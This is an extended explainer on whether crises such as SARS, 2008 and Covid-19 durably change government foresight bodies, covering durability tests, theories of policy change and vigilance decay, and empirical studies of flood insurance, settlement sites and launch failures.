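# Do crises durably change how institutions practice foresight?

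## What foresight bodies do and how to tell whether one has lasted

Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to inform present decisions. Governments practise it through small units in a prime minister's office or a ministry, through parliamentary committees, and through agencies that watch for one kind of danger, such as disease or financial instability. They often found or enlarge such bodies after a disaster, when the public wants to know why nobody foresaw it. Whether a new office still does its job ten or twenty years later is harder to establish than its opening date.

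Seven crises supply most of the cases:

- 2001: the terrorist attacks of 11 September in the United States
- 2003: the epidemic of SARS, a severe respiratory disease
- 2008: the global financial crisis
- 2009: the H1N1 influenza pandemic
- 2014: the Ebola epidemic in West Africa
- 2015: the South Korean outbreak of MERS, another respiratory disease
- 2020: the Covid-19 pandemic

### The basic kinds of work

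*Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice*, written for the OECD by Prítyi, Docherty and Lavery (2021), defines strategic foresight as a structured, explicit way of exploring "multiple futures" to inform decisions. Forecasting, by contrast, extends past trends, perhaps with a high and a low variant, and assumes that the system behind them will keep working as before. The Government Office for Science warns in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for British officials, that forecasting models become less reliable over longer periods because the system itself can change. Foresight staff therefore ask how a policy would fare in each of several futures, without trying to predict which one will happen.

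Horizon scanning is the regular search for early signs of new threats and changes. Scanners look for what practitioners call weak signals, facts that at first look like background noise. According to the Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025), such a fact may prove to be part of a significant pattern once someone connects it with other information.

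Scenarios describe different worlds that could plausibly come about. One common method crosses two large uncertainties to produce four worlds. The example in the British guide crosses whether the United Kingdom leads or follows in innovation with whether nations are open or closed. Planners then test an existing policy in each world to find where it fails. They don't have to believe that any of the four will happen. The OECD, in its *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy*, likewise describes its 25 possible disruptions for 2030 to 2050 as hypothetical, "not predictions".

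A risk register is a list of risks, each with an assessed likelihood and impact, which officials update at intervals. The UK government, for example, published its current register, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July 2026, and explains the method in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The register covers 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios. Assessors score likelihood from 1 (below 0.2 per cent) to 5 (above 25 per cent), and impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). They look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious acts, because these threats change faster. The scenario they score is the reasonable worst case, the most severe version of a risk that planners judge plausible enough to plan for. Horizon scanning is supposed to find the dangers that a register misses because officials cannot yet name them.

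An early-warning office monitors data to alert decision-makers to a developing danger. It is one part of an early-warning system, which the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, in *Early warning system* (2017), divides into knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, communication of warnings, and preparedness to respond. It cautions that failure in one component can cause the whole system to fail. The office usually controls the monitoring and some of the communication, but the people who must respond work for somebody else.

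### One signal, from a trade journal to a minister

In a fictional example, a country of ten million people has a foresight unit with three staff, who rely on ten volunteer scanners in other departments. One scanner, a customs official who reads Portuguese, reads in a trade journal that a chemical plant in Portugal will stop making a coagulant, the substance that makes dirt in river water clump together so that filters can catch it. Her country's waterworks buy most of their coagulant from that plant and the rest from a smaller one at home.

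A scanner writes one page on what a journal reported, how it bears on government business and why it caught her attention. She adds the date, a link to the original and a guess at how soon the matter could become serious. The Government Office for Science recommends roughly this format. Ten scanners who each write one page a week produce sixty pages in six weeks.

The staff then check the pages against their original sources and group them by theme. They nearly file the coagulant note as minor industry news. But a second scanner has written that high gas prices threaten chemical plants across the region, and a third that a neighbouring government is drafting export bans on essential chemicals. The staff therefore put all three notes in one folder.

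For the assessment, the unit invites water engineers and purchasing managers to a half-day workshop. They estimate about a 3 per cent chance over five years of a serious shortage, which would leave several cities without safe tap water. On the British scales that would score 3 for likelihood and 5 for impact. The Government Office for Science suggests that a scanning report cover perhaps four to eight developments, with room for unlikely but very harmful ones, so the unit keeps the coagulant shortage in its report. The unit then builds four scenarios from two uncertainties, whether the domestic plant stays open and whether borders stay open. The waterworks' current plan is to buy on the open market when stocks run low and to rely on the domestic plant in an emergency. The plan works in three of the four scenarios, with some strain, and fails in the one where both the plant and the borders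 close.

The head of the unit gives the deputy minister for water a two-page paper that includes the price of one option, a ninety-day stockpile. If the unit followed the advice of Britain's Government Office for Science, the deputy minister has already taken part in the workshop. The office holds that futures work has much more effect through decision-makers who join in the process than through those who only receive a final report.

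The deputy minister can now buy the stockpile, refuse it because flood defences need the money more, or file the assessment away without making a decision. The assessment counts as used in the first two cases, because it informed a decision, but not in the third. An early-warning office would have picked up the same danger later. Its analysts would track weekly stocks at the waterworks and telephone the ministry when supplies fell below an agreed level, such as thirty days.

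Governments often fail to act on foresight work. Monteiro and Dal Borgo (2023), in *Supporting decision making with strategic foresight*, another OECD paper, call this the "impact gap". Their main example is Covid-19. Many OECD countries had classed a pandemic as a highly probable risk, yet did very little to prepare for its effects, such as a surge in demand for protective equipment. The School of International Futures reached much the same view in *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), a study for the British government based on interviews and a workshop with practitioners. Both are broad judgements, without a count of which countries did what, but they agree that collection and assessment worked and that the failure came in acting on the results.

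### Four tests of durability

A foresight body has lasted in the full sense if it still exists, it has kept its resources, it still produces its work, and decision-makers use that work. The evidence for each condition is in a different set of files.

Existence is the easiest to check, from a statute, a decree or an organisation chart. Estonia's Foresight Act establishes both a Foresight Council and a Foresight Centre within the parliament. When a body is merged or renamed, it is sensible to count it as surviving if a successor takes over its mandate and carries on its work. A founding law can also remain in force after a body loses its funding. The US Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science and technology, in 1972 and ended its funding in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress* (2006). The founding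 law was still in place when researchers at the same service later listed five options for Congress. The first, according to the summary that Claremont McKenna College posted, was to re-establish the office "Without Changes to Its Statute".

Staff counts and budgets help show whether a foresight body has lasted, but only when tracked over several years, with budgets corrected for inflation. Policy Horizons Canada, the federal foresight organisation, had more than 40 full-time employees when Prítyi and colleagues described it, which made it one of the largest of its kind, but that figure covers only one point in time. Staff counts can also include people who spend little time on foresight. At the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, over a third of the 240 employees regularly worked on foresight projects "to some extent", which might amount to eighty posts or to twenty. Anticipatory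 capacity is a broader term that covers staff, money, data, routines and access to decision-makers. A unit can therefore lose capacity while its budget holds steady, for example if its head loses a weekly meeting with the prime minister.

A publication series is the natural record of a foresight body's output. Finland's government has produced a report on the future in each parliamentary term since the 1990s, and a New Zealand law of 2020 requires the head of every government department to publish a long-term briefing every three years. A gap in such a series is easy to spot. It is less certain that a duty is being carried out when it produces no series. In 1974 the US House of Representatives adopted a rule that nearly all its standing committees must do forecasting in their own fields, but some of the School of International Futures' interviewees said that very few committees comply and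 that nobody holds the others to account. Even when a series is complete, somebody has to compare the editions, because an office can reissue last year's text under a new date.

Use is the hardest test to apply. To prove that foresight work was used, a researcher would have to trace a decision to it through minutes, a budget document or the testimony of the people in the room. Such proof is rare even where foresight is well established. Prítyi and colleagues note that influence on policy is generally indirect. Policymakers told the School of International Futures that they valued foresight, but the researchers found it much harder to show that a given piece of work had caused a given change in policy, partly because the effect comes years later. The people who run foresight units also have an interest in reading such evidence generously.

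Foresight bodies record indirect evidence of whether their work is used, and that evidence varies in strength. Finnish and Estonian practitioners follow political discussions and parliamentary debates, but a member can mention a report without changing their vote. Staff at the Estonian centre also compare old scenarios with what happened, which tests the quality of the work more than its use. Spain's National Foresight and Strategy Office, founded in 2020, sends weekly briefs to the head of government, which shows that the office has access. Singapore is a better place to look for evidence of use. Its finance ministry has a foresight unit with a mandate to build futures work into budgeting, and a budget process leaves papers that show which options officials considered and dropped.

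### How a body can pass one test and fail another

In a hypothetical case, a parliament creates an Office for Emerging Threats by law a year after a deadly attack. It opens with thirty staff, and its director briefs the prime minister every month. Ten years later, after a reorganisation, it has six staff and sits inside a larger ministry, and its director reports to someone who reports to a minister. It still publishes its threat review each spring. When the next disaster arrives, journalists find it described in the latest edition, but no minister remembers reading about it. The office passes the test of existence and its output continues, at least in form, but it has lost most of its resources and fails the test of use. This is called hollowing out, the loss of staff, money or mission while a body legally continues to exist.

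The results differ because different people control them and face different consequences. Abolishing the office would take a vote in parliament, with the victims' families watching, while leaving a vacancy unfilled takes no vote. The annual review depends mostly on the staff, who have every reason to keep publishing, but a minister can ignore it without consequences until a disaster happens. We should therefore expect the office to remain in law after its budget is cut, and to keep publishing after people stop reading its reviews.

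Finland's experience suggests that a gap of this kind can open without any visible decline. Prítyi and colleagues describe the Finnish system as one of the most elaborate in the world and present it as a success. A 2022 OECD assessment, summarised by Monteiro and Dal Borgo, also called it one of the most advanced, but found that its foresight activities were "not part of core government processes" and did not contribute directly to ministries' strategic plans. These findings are compatible because Prítyi and colleagues were looking for well-established institutions and drew on interviews with practitioners, while the later assessors examined whether foresight informed the ministries' own decisions.

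Foresight can also continue without a central unit. Germany has no central foresight body, but several of its ministries and agencies do foresight work themselves. If a government closed its central unit and its departments took over the routines, the unit would fail the first test but the practice would pass the other three. The question is how institutions practise foresight, so whether the work continues matters more than whether the unit survives.

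### The comparisons that the question needs

To learn whether a crisis changed anything, a researcher with good records on all four counts first needs to compare the same body before and after it. The period before should cover several years, because a budget that was already growing by 5 per cent a year may have kept growing. The period after should be longer still, because nearly every measure looks durable twelve months after a disaster. Precautions may gradually relax when no further incident occurs, which is known as atrophy of vigilance. If the crisis created the body, the researcher has to find out who did the job before, and with how many people.

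A crisis may also reduce an institution's foresight work. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some practitioners told the School of International Futures that demand for their work had increased radically, while others described a significant retreat from long-term planning. A crisis also takes up staff time and money that would otherwise go to thinking about the next one.

Later crises also make it harder to tell whether a body has lasted because of the crisis that prompted it. A disease-warning unit that opened after SARS never went more than six years without another outbreak from the list above, so its survival might owe as much to H1N1 and Ebola as to SARS. The list contains only one financial crisis, so the offices governments founded in response to it have gone longer without another crisis of the same kind. In one respect, that makes them a stricter test of whether a crisis has lasting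 effects.

The other comparison is with bodies that governments created without a crisis. If six out of ten post-crisis offices are still working after ten years, but so are six out of ten ordinary offices, the crisis has not made them last longer, though it may have led governments to create more of them. Only a clearly lower figure for the ordinary offices would point to a lasting effect. Without this comparison, it is easy to credit foresight, or crises, with too much. For example, the School of International Futures mentions Singapore's quick recovery from the 2008 crisis as a sign of the value of its long-standing foresight capacity, but Singapore differs in many other ways from countries that recovered more slowly.

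The year a body was founded is not enough to show whether it belongs in the crisis group or the group without a crisis. The Center for Strategic Foresight, which the US Government Accountability Office set up in 2018, seems to belong in the group without a crisis, as does the Office of Technology Assessment. The Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future dates from 1993, and Prítyi and colleagues report that the Finnish emphasis on foresight developed after an economic crisis in the early 1990s, which suggests that the committee belongs in the crisis group. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures opened in 2010, soon after the financial crisis and H1N1, but practitioners there trace the country's habit of looking ahead to its size and exposure. The reasons founders gave at the time, in a bill, a decree or a speech, are better evidence than the date, though politicians sometimes use a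 recent disaster to pass a plan they had already prepared.

Published studies are of limited help with the comparison because of how their cases were chosen. Prítyi and colleagues studied countries with well-established systems and state that their interviewees are not a representative sample. The School of International Futures picked eight countries from a longer list, partly for how active and influential their foresight already was. Units that closed after three years rarely appear in such studies, so a feature that all the survivors share, such as a champion in high office, may have been just as common among the units that closed.

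## Theories of lasting change and theories of decay

Ten years after a crisis, a foresight body it created may be nearly at full strength or almost gone, and scholars have theories that would explain either result. Witek and Schwartz (2022) compare these theories directly in *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*. Scholars of the political agenda expect change after a disaster to last, because the disaster alters who makes policy and leads governments to found new institutions. The theory of atrophy of vigilance predicts that precautions begin to relax within one or two years if nothing further goes wrong, and that the decay is well advanced within ten.

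### Reasons to expect lasting change

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon explained why governments adopt proposals they have ignored for years. He described three processes that run mostly independently. Officials notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and elections and shifts in the public mood change what politicians want. When the three briefly line up, a policy window opens, and an advocate can attach a proposal to a problem that politicians are eager to solve. Disasters often open these windows. An official who has argued for a horizon-scanning unit for years may get it within months of an epidemic, from a new minister who wants to announce a response.

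In Kingdon's theory, policy windows close quickly, because officials decide they have dealt with the matter, or fail to agree and move on, or the minister who cared about it leaves. What remains after ten years should therefore depend heavily on what advocates got into law before the window closed. An office with its own statute should still exist, while a promise to strengthen an existing office may never have been kept. But the theory explains how governments adopt proposals, and gives no particular reason to think a new office will keep its staff.

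Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, looked more closely at disasters in *After Disaster* (1997). He defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that affects a particular place or group. The public and policymakers also learn of it at almost the same time, so officials cannot prepare their account before their critics hear the news. Birkland found that such an event has more effect when an organised group of specialists is ready to use it. Seismologists and engineers did so after American earthquakes, but hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates. By this reasoning, a disease-warning office has better prospects over ten years than a general foresight unit, because doctors and epidemiologists outside government will notice if it shrinks.

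A disaster can also put a problem on the agenda without winning many votes for legislation. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* examines whether members of the US Congress became more likely to support risk legislation after five disasters, including the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. On average, they were less likely to vote for the bills tied to the disasters. This doesn't refute Birkland, since Congress was at least voting on the subject, and the bills may have been stricter than usual. But a burst of legislative activity may not mean that legislators have changed their minds.

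The strongest grounds for expecting change to last come from the theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which long periods of stability alternate with sudden change. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones describe American policy this way. Programmes run for years under standard procedures with little public attention, until a crisis demands a quick response and governments create new programmes and end old ones. The explanation, which also appears in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, is that governments, like people, have limited attention. Leaders can follow only a few subjects closely and leave the rest to specialists, who tend to keep things as they are. When a subject reaches the leaders, many people act on it at once, and each action draws in others.

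The new arrangements can then become as hard to shift as the old ones were. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) describes how the politics of an issue changes once an organisation exists to deal with it. Nobody has to prove any longer that the issue is the government's business. The organisation has money and staff to resist cuts, the people it serves may have a right to a say, and its professional employees want to keep deciding how the work is done. Before the crisis nobody had a stake in such an office, but a minister who now wants to close it has to take something away from people who will object.

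If this is right, foresight capacity ten years after a crisis should be close to its level when the new arrangements were completed. The theory also allows for sudden losses of capacity, such as when Congress ended funding for the US Office of Technology Assessment.

### Reasons to expect decay

Anthony Downs, an American economist, described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in a 1972 essay on the environment, which Thingfinder's blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) quotes at length. In the first stage, a problem is already serious, but only experts and interest groups are alarmed. In the second, dramatic events alarm the public, which is confident that society can soon solve the problem. In the third, people realise how much money a solution would take and how much those who benefit from the way things are would have to sacrifice. In the fourth, people grow discouraged, threatened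 or bored, and another issue is usually attracting attention. In the fifth, the problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals.

Downs thought that this cycle applies only to problems that harm a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. Preparing for disasters easily meets the last condition, since a risk review in a quiet year gives newspapers little to report.

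Downs's cycle describes public attention, and he was less pessimistic about institutions. He wrote that the programmes and agencies governments create during the period of alarm "almost always persist", and that a problem that has been through the cycle almost always gets more attention and effort afterwards than one the public has not yet discovered. His example, the Office of Economic Opportunity, supports this over ten years but only partly over twenty. It opened in 1964 as part of President Johnson's War on Poverty and still existed when he wrote. Congress replaced it with another agency in 1975 and abolished that agency in 1981, though some of the office's programmes, such as Head Start for preschool children, continued in other departments.

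Peters and Hogwood tested the cycle on 2,071 organisational changes in the US federal government between March 1933 and mid-1982. They counted every case they could find in which the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas that they single out, including defence, welfare and transport, activity after the peak was on average 66 per cent higher than before it. They conclude that activity falls from its peak but does not return to its earlier low level.

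That figure is weaker support for Downs than it looks. The count for the 1930s begins in 1933 and the count for the 1970s runs to mid-1982, so the earliest period is short and the latest is long. Transport, which peaked in the 1960s, averaged about 2.2 changes a year before that decade and 1.8 a year after it. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s and is not among the five, had 17 per cent of its changes in the 1930s and an average of 16 per cent in each later decade. The count also measures how busy governments were rather than how much capacity they had, because closing an office adds to the total just as opening one does.

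Their findings on what happens to new organisations are more useful. In commerce, which includes labour in their classification, the government created 50 organisations in the 1930s and only 8 in the 1940s. But in 54 of the 71 changes in the 1940s, one organisation replaced another. An official looking ten years later for an agency of the New Deal, President Roosevelt's programme against the Depression, might well have found it under a different name and parent department.

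In *Nothing Recedes Like Success* (1992), the American sociologist William Freudenburg gives reasons why an organisation might relax even if it never closes. He objects to risk assessments that assume organisations will keep following their own safety plans. His main example is the tanker Exxon Valdez, which ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The first of his three mechanisms is boredom. More than 8,000 tankers had used the port over more than a decade without a catastrophe. On the night of the accident, the captain had gone to his quarters and left the third mate in charge, and the Coast Guard staff on duty were not watching the radar they still had.

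The next mechanism is cost. Organisations under pressure to save money protect what they regard as their main work, which is rarely safety. The Coast Guard had cut its radar staff at the port from 60 to 36 since 1984. Alyeska, the oil companies' consortium that ran the pipeline, had disbanded its emergency response team in 1982. After the oil price crashed in 1986, the state agency that was supposed to supervise Alyeska went down to a four-day week. Freudenburg points out that if precautions had prevented the spill, nobody would have known. Someone preparing a budget in a quiet year can therefore see what a precaution costs but not what it prevents.

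The last mechanism is that staff gradually start to pursue the means instead of the end. They come to care about the size of their budget, or they count outputs such as regulations issued because the safety these should produce is hard to measure. A foresight unit might similarly have a target of twelve scanning reports a year, which it can meet whether or not anybody reads them.

Under this theory, after ten quiet years an institution should have lost most of what it gained, and a new accident should restore it. Freudenburg's diagram of the process runs from one accident to the next but has no dates on its time axis, and the timetable of one or two years and then ten is Witek and Schwartz's. These periods are therefore best treated as rough. Freudenburg wrote only about technological risks that institutions manage over years or decades, but others have used his idea more widely. Maret (2013),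 in *Freudenburg Beyond Borders*, applied it to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Flood specialists call a similar idea the "flood memory half-life". The blog post *Flood memory half-life* (Inkstain, 2011) quotes a book reporting that flood insurance coverage in California peaked soon after the floods of 1997 and then declined. Insurance is a private precaution, so its decline suggests that forgetting isn't only a fault of bureaucracies, and that officials who cut flood budgets may be following their voters.

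Christopher Pollitt, a scholar of public management, described how institutions could forget even if money and attention held up. He argued, in work on institutional amnesia from 2000 onwards, that modern governments may forget more readily than old-fashioned bureaucracies did, because they reorganise more often, move staff between posts faster and keep poorer records. When the people who remember why a precaution exists leave, their successors see a rule that costs money and has no obvious purpose. Alastair Stark, a political scientist, has studied the same problem by interviewing officials in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand about what became of the lessons of past crises. If amnesia is the main danger, a body may have its full budget after ten years but few people who can explain its routines. Staff turnover would then be a better warning sign than the number of posts.

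But a decline after a crisis is not always a failure. In *The Prevention Cycle*, Heerma van Voss describes spending on prevention as a cycle of boom and bust. Media attention and public fear raise it, then competing budget demands reduce it, helped by a tendency to underrate unlikely dangers as time passes. He regards the cycle as harmful overall but accepts that learning or efficiency may explain some of the adjustment. Governments may spend too much in a panic, and ten quiet years are some evidence that a danger was smaller than it seemed. A researcher who finds that an office has shrunk from forty staff to twenty therefore needs to ask whether twenty can do the job.

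### Whether a watchdog can prevent the decay

The policy scholar George Busenberg accepts that vigilance may fade but argues that governments can prevent this with sentinel organisations. Witek and Schwartz define these as permanent, independent institutions that maintain vigilance through continuous monitoring and learning. Busenberg based his argument on two decades of regulation after the Exxon Valdez spill, including the work of government-mandated advisory councils. He reviewed Witek and Schwartz's paper, so their summary of his view is probably fair.

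A sentinel would probably help. Watching the danger is its main work, so it will not treat the danger as a side issue when money is short. If it sits outside the agency it watches, that agency's managers cannot quietly cut it. Its staff also have a reason to remember the original disaster, because it created their jobs. If Busenberg is right, precautions with a sentinel should still be close to their post-crisis level after ten years, even without another accident.

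Nuclear power and civil aviation offer some further support. Witek and Schwartz note that regulation and professional practice have largely maintained vigilance in both, although serious accidents are rare. But pilots and plant operators deal with the hazard every working day. Freudenburg reports limited research on aircraft carriers and similar systems that suggests people do better in jobs that demand constant attention than in jobs watching equipment run itself. The work of an office waiting for the next pandemic is closer to the second kind.

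The main difficulty is that whoever funds a sentinel can also cut its budget. In their comparison of Canada, the United States and South Korea, Witek and Schwartz conclude that the Canadian and American bodies looked like sentinels but lacked enough independence. They suggest making such bodies answer directly to the legislature, or requiring a special majority to override their advice. The argument also becomes circular if we call a body a sentinel only when it has kept its independence, because sentinels will then always seem to work. A fair test would classify bodies by the powers and funding they had when they opened and then check what became of them.

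### Plans and registers that reassure

Theories of decay assume that a crisis produced something useful that later weakened. Lee Clarke, an American sociologist, and Michael Power, a British scholar of accounting, raise the possibility that some of what a crisis produces was never much use. Clarke studied the Exxon oil spill in Alaska soon after it happened. He writes in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* that modern societies increasingly depend on organisations to rescue them from accidents. Freudenburg, drawing on Clarke's work, reports that at least five contingency plans were in effect at the time of the spill. All of them assumed that the equipment would be ready and that the organisations would divide up the work almost at once.

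The organisations spent much of the first few days blaming one another. The most effective early response came from local fishermen, who had no plan. They found floating barriers in Norway, had them shipped to Alaska and placed them around fish hatcheries. Clarke explains this by arguing that organisations exist to do routine things well, and that routines make them inflexible. Exxon was good at exploring for oil but poor at handling a disaster. The plans had stayed in force even though earlier drills went badly.

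In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke called such papers fantasy documents. Organisations write them for dangers they have little experience of and may have no means of controlling, and the documents help persuade regulators and the public that the organisations are in control. Power argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that organisations increasingly manage the risk to their own reputation, and that formal risk procedures help them show afterwards that they acted properly. If a department listed a danger in its risk register, scored it and reviewed it every year, its officials can defend themselves when the danger arrives, even if nobody bought any equipment.

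On this view, the plan or register should still look well maintained after ten years, and may even be longer than before, because updating it takes little work and abandoning it would be embarrassing. But few decisions would depend on it, and perhaps few did even in its first year. A register can both reassure the public and help officials to prepare, so its existence does not show whether Clarke and Power or their critics are right. The useful evidence is whether anybody bought, moved or rehearsed something because of an entry in it.

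An honest assessment may also fail to reach the person who could act on it. Freudenburg assumes, generously in his view, a correlation of 0.7 between what a specialist knows about an issue and what their supervisor knows. If the same correlation holds at each step up the hierarchy, it falls to 0.49 after two steps and about 0.08 after seven. The 0.7 is only an assumption, but it gives a rough idea of what is lost when the head of a foresight unit no longer briefs the prime minister directly and has to go through a senior official.

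### A model of what remains

A simple formula helps to show what the theorists disagree about. It is an illustration, and it is not fitted to data:

C(t) = F + S·e^(−t/τ)

C(t) is a body's anticipatory capacity t years after a crisis. F is the permanent floor, the capacity that would remain however long the quiet lasted. S is the surge, the temporary extra capacity that the crisis brought, and τ (tau) is the decay time in years, which sets how fast the surge fades. If τ is 4, then 61 per cent of the surge remains after two years, 29 per cent after five and 8 per cent after ten. This fits the timetable for atrophy of vigilance reasonably well, with a visible loss by the second year and little left by the tenth.

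In this formula, the dispute is whether a crisis raises F or only adds S. Baumgartner and Jones expect F to rise and stay up until something else disturbs it. Kingdon's theory implies that F rises by whatever advocates made permanent before the window closed. Downs expects attention to fade but F to remain somewhat higher. Under Freudenburg's theory, F hardly changes, and each accident only adds a new S. If Busenberg is right, a sentinel organisation either turns part of S into F or makes τ very long. The staff turnover that worried Pollitt would make τ shorter.

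Suppose a unit has 10 staff before a crisis and 40 just after it, so every theory has to explain the same 30 new posts. In the first row below, all 30 are surge posts. In the second, 20 become permanent and 10 are surge posts. In the third, all 30 are surge posts, but the decay time is 20 years instead of 4.

| Staff after the crisis | At once | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
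| F = 10, S = 30, τ = 4 | 40 | 28 | 19 | 12 | 10 |
| F = 30, S = 10, τ = 4 | 40 | 36 | 33 | 31 | 30 |
| F = 10, S = 30, τ = 20 | 40 | 37 | 33 | 28 | 21 |

The first two cases are easy to tell apart after five years, when one unit has 19 staff and the other 33. But the unit with the higher floor and the one with slow decay both have 33 staff at that point. After ten years they differ by only three posts, and an ordinary budget round could easily add or remove that many. The gap is clear only after twenty years. An evaluation five years after a crisis can therefore rule out fast decay, but it cannot show that a change is permanent.

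Repeated crises make this harder still. If an equal crisis comes every five years and τ is 4, 29 per cent of S remains just before the second crisis and about 37 per cent just before the third. Because what is left of each surge adds to the next, the remainder settles at about 0.4 S, or 12 staff above the floor of 10 in the example. Once it has, a researcher who visited the unit just before each crisis would find 22 staff every time and might take this for its permanent size. If the crises then stopped, the unit would be down to about 13 staff ten years after the last one. This could matter especially for disease-warning bodies, given how regularly outbreaks have followed SARS.

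The formula also represents capacity as one number, but each of the four tests of durability could have its own floor and decay time. In a hollowed-out office that still publishes, Downs would be right about the institution, Freudenburg about its resources, and Clarke and Power about its reports. A crisis would have raised the floor for the office's existence and publications, but not for the use of its work.

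## Measured attention and spending after disasters

The decay formula, with its permanent floor F and fading surge S, used invented staff numbers. Researchers have measured how real precautions fade after a disaster, but mostly among householders, companies and voters. Foresight bodies only partly resemble any of these groups.

### Flood insurance and village sites

American flood insurance is useful for measuring how long a disaster affects behaviour. The federal government sets rates nationally, so a flood hardly changes the price, and homeowners decide each year whether to buy it. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2014) found that purchases jump in the year after a flood and then decline steadily to their earlier level.

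Gallagher obtained the number of flood insurance policies in each community for every year from 1980 to 2007 and matched these counts with the floods for which the president had declared a disaster. The most precise figures cover 1990 to 2007, when there were 643 such floods. The event study compares the number of policies per person in a community before and after its flood, accounting for other changes in the same state that year. Because communities don't choose when a flood arrives, the remaining difference should be the flood's effect. Purchases showed no trend in the years before a flood, which supports this interpretation.

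Compared with the year before a flood, flooded communities had 8 per cent more flood insurance policies per person in the year of the flood and 9 per cent more the year after. Nine years after the flood, the difference was becoming hard to distinguish from statistical noise. This is consistent with a decay time of about four years, which would leave a difference of roughly 1 per cent by then. When another flood hit the same community, purchases rose and fell again in much the same way, so the earlier flood does not seem to have produced a lasting increase.

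News coverage had an effect of its own. In communities that stayed dry but shared a local television market with a flooded one, purchases rose by about a third as much as in the flooded one, and the rise lasted six years. Homeowners reacted just as strongly when the flooded community's flood history was quite unlike their own.

Gallagher considers two explanations for the decline that could also apply to a government office. Residents may forget, or those who remember may move away and be replaced by newcomers who know only the floods since they arrived. Purchases fell quickly in growing communities but stayed close to their peak in shrinking ones. However, counties with many arrivals did not differ significantly from counties with few, so the evidence on newcomers is mixed. If turnover matters, that would support Pollitt's argument about institutional amnesia.

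The decline may be reasonable. Most communities had decades of flood records, so one more flood gave residents little new information, and some may have bought too much insurance in the first year. Gallagher is inclined to think that households normally have too little cover, but acknowledges that most pay 30 to 40 per cent more than their expected damage. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014), a study of 153 counties in Georgia from 1978 to 2010, reports, like *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, that recent floods raise purchases and that the effect quickly fades.

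Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, looked for a similar pattern over nine centuries in what is now the Czech Republic. They chose seven extreme floods on the river Vltava between 1118 and 1845, and used written records and archaeological finds to date the founding of 1,293 towns and villages. They measured the height of each settlement's centre above the nearest watercourse, then compared settlements founded in the 25 years before a flood with those founded in the two 25-year periods after it.

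For about 25 years after a flood, people founded new settlements on higher ground. In the following 25 years, they built at about the same height as before the flood. Fanta and colleagues conclude that memory of the flood depended on living witnesses. Chronicles still contained records of the floods after the witnesses had died, but these apparently had little influence on where people built.

The cause of this pattern is less clear than the pattern itself. Settlement heights rose more in the rest of the country, which the researchers had intended as the comparison area, than in the Vltava basin. They attribute this to many of the floods having struck much of Central Europe. Among the 252 settlements they could check against flood-zone maps, the overall share inside a flood zone did not differ significantly before and after the floods. Founders may have remembered the danger but accepted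 it, because they needed water every day and an extreme flood came once in several generations.

The effect on insurance lasted about nine years and the effect on village sites about 25 years. The floods in the Czech study were much rarer and more severe, which may explain some of the difference. The decisions also differ, because a homeowner can drop a policy by not paying the next premium, while a village built on high ground stays there after its founders have died. An office's budget is more like the insurance policy and its founding law more like the village, so the insurance result is a better guide to the office's resources than to its legal existence. Gallagher suggests that multi-year or automatically renewed policies could keep insurance purchases at their post-flood level. A multi-year budget might similarly protect an early-warning office's funding, at least until the budget's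 term ended.

### Rocket launches and drug errors

Organisations keep records and write procedures, so they might forget more slowly than homeowners. The management scholars Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai tested what organisations learn from failure in satellite and spacecraft launches. They reviewed more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures, according to *Making the Most of Failure*, strategy+business' summary of their 2010 paper. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not.

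Madsen and Desai also estimated that a year later, organisations kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes. They inferred this from how well past launches predicted the next result, using a model in which older launches could count for less. If an organisation lost 11 per cent of its remaining knowledge from failures every year, it would still have about 56 per cent after five years and 31 per cent after ten. That corresponds to a decay time of eight to nine years, about twice the estimate from the insurance figures.

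In the University of Colorado Denver press release *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai contrasts two space shuttle flights. On an Atlantis flight, a piece of insulation broke off and damaged a rocket booster, but the mission succeeded and there was little investigation. When insulation broke off Columbia soon afterwards, the shuttle was destroyed, its seven crew members died, and investigators recommended 29 changes. A horizon-scanning unit mostly deals with events like the Atlantis one, where the danger is visible but nobody has been hurt.

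Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, give a reason to doubt the launch results. They list Madsen and Desai's paper among several that predict the next outcome from the running totals of past successes and failures. To test this method, they generated an artificial record of 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes, so the record contained no learning. The method still produced a statistically significant result, with each past failure appearing to cut the chance of another by about 3 percentage points.

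The error comes from how the totals grow. Between two failures, the total of successes rises while the total of failures stays the same, and that stretch always ends with the next failure. The calculation therefore shows the danger growing with each success. Since the real chance of failure is constant, the calculation has to offset this by showing the danger falling after each failure.

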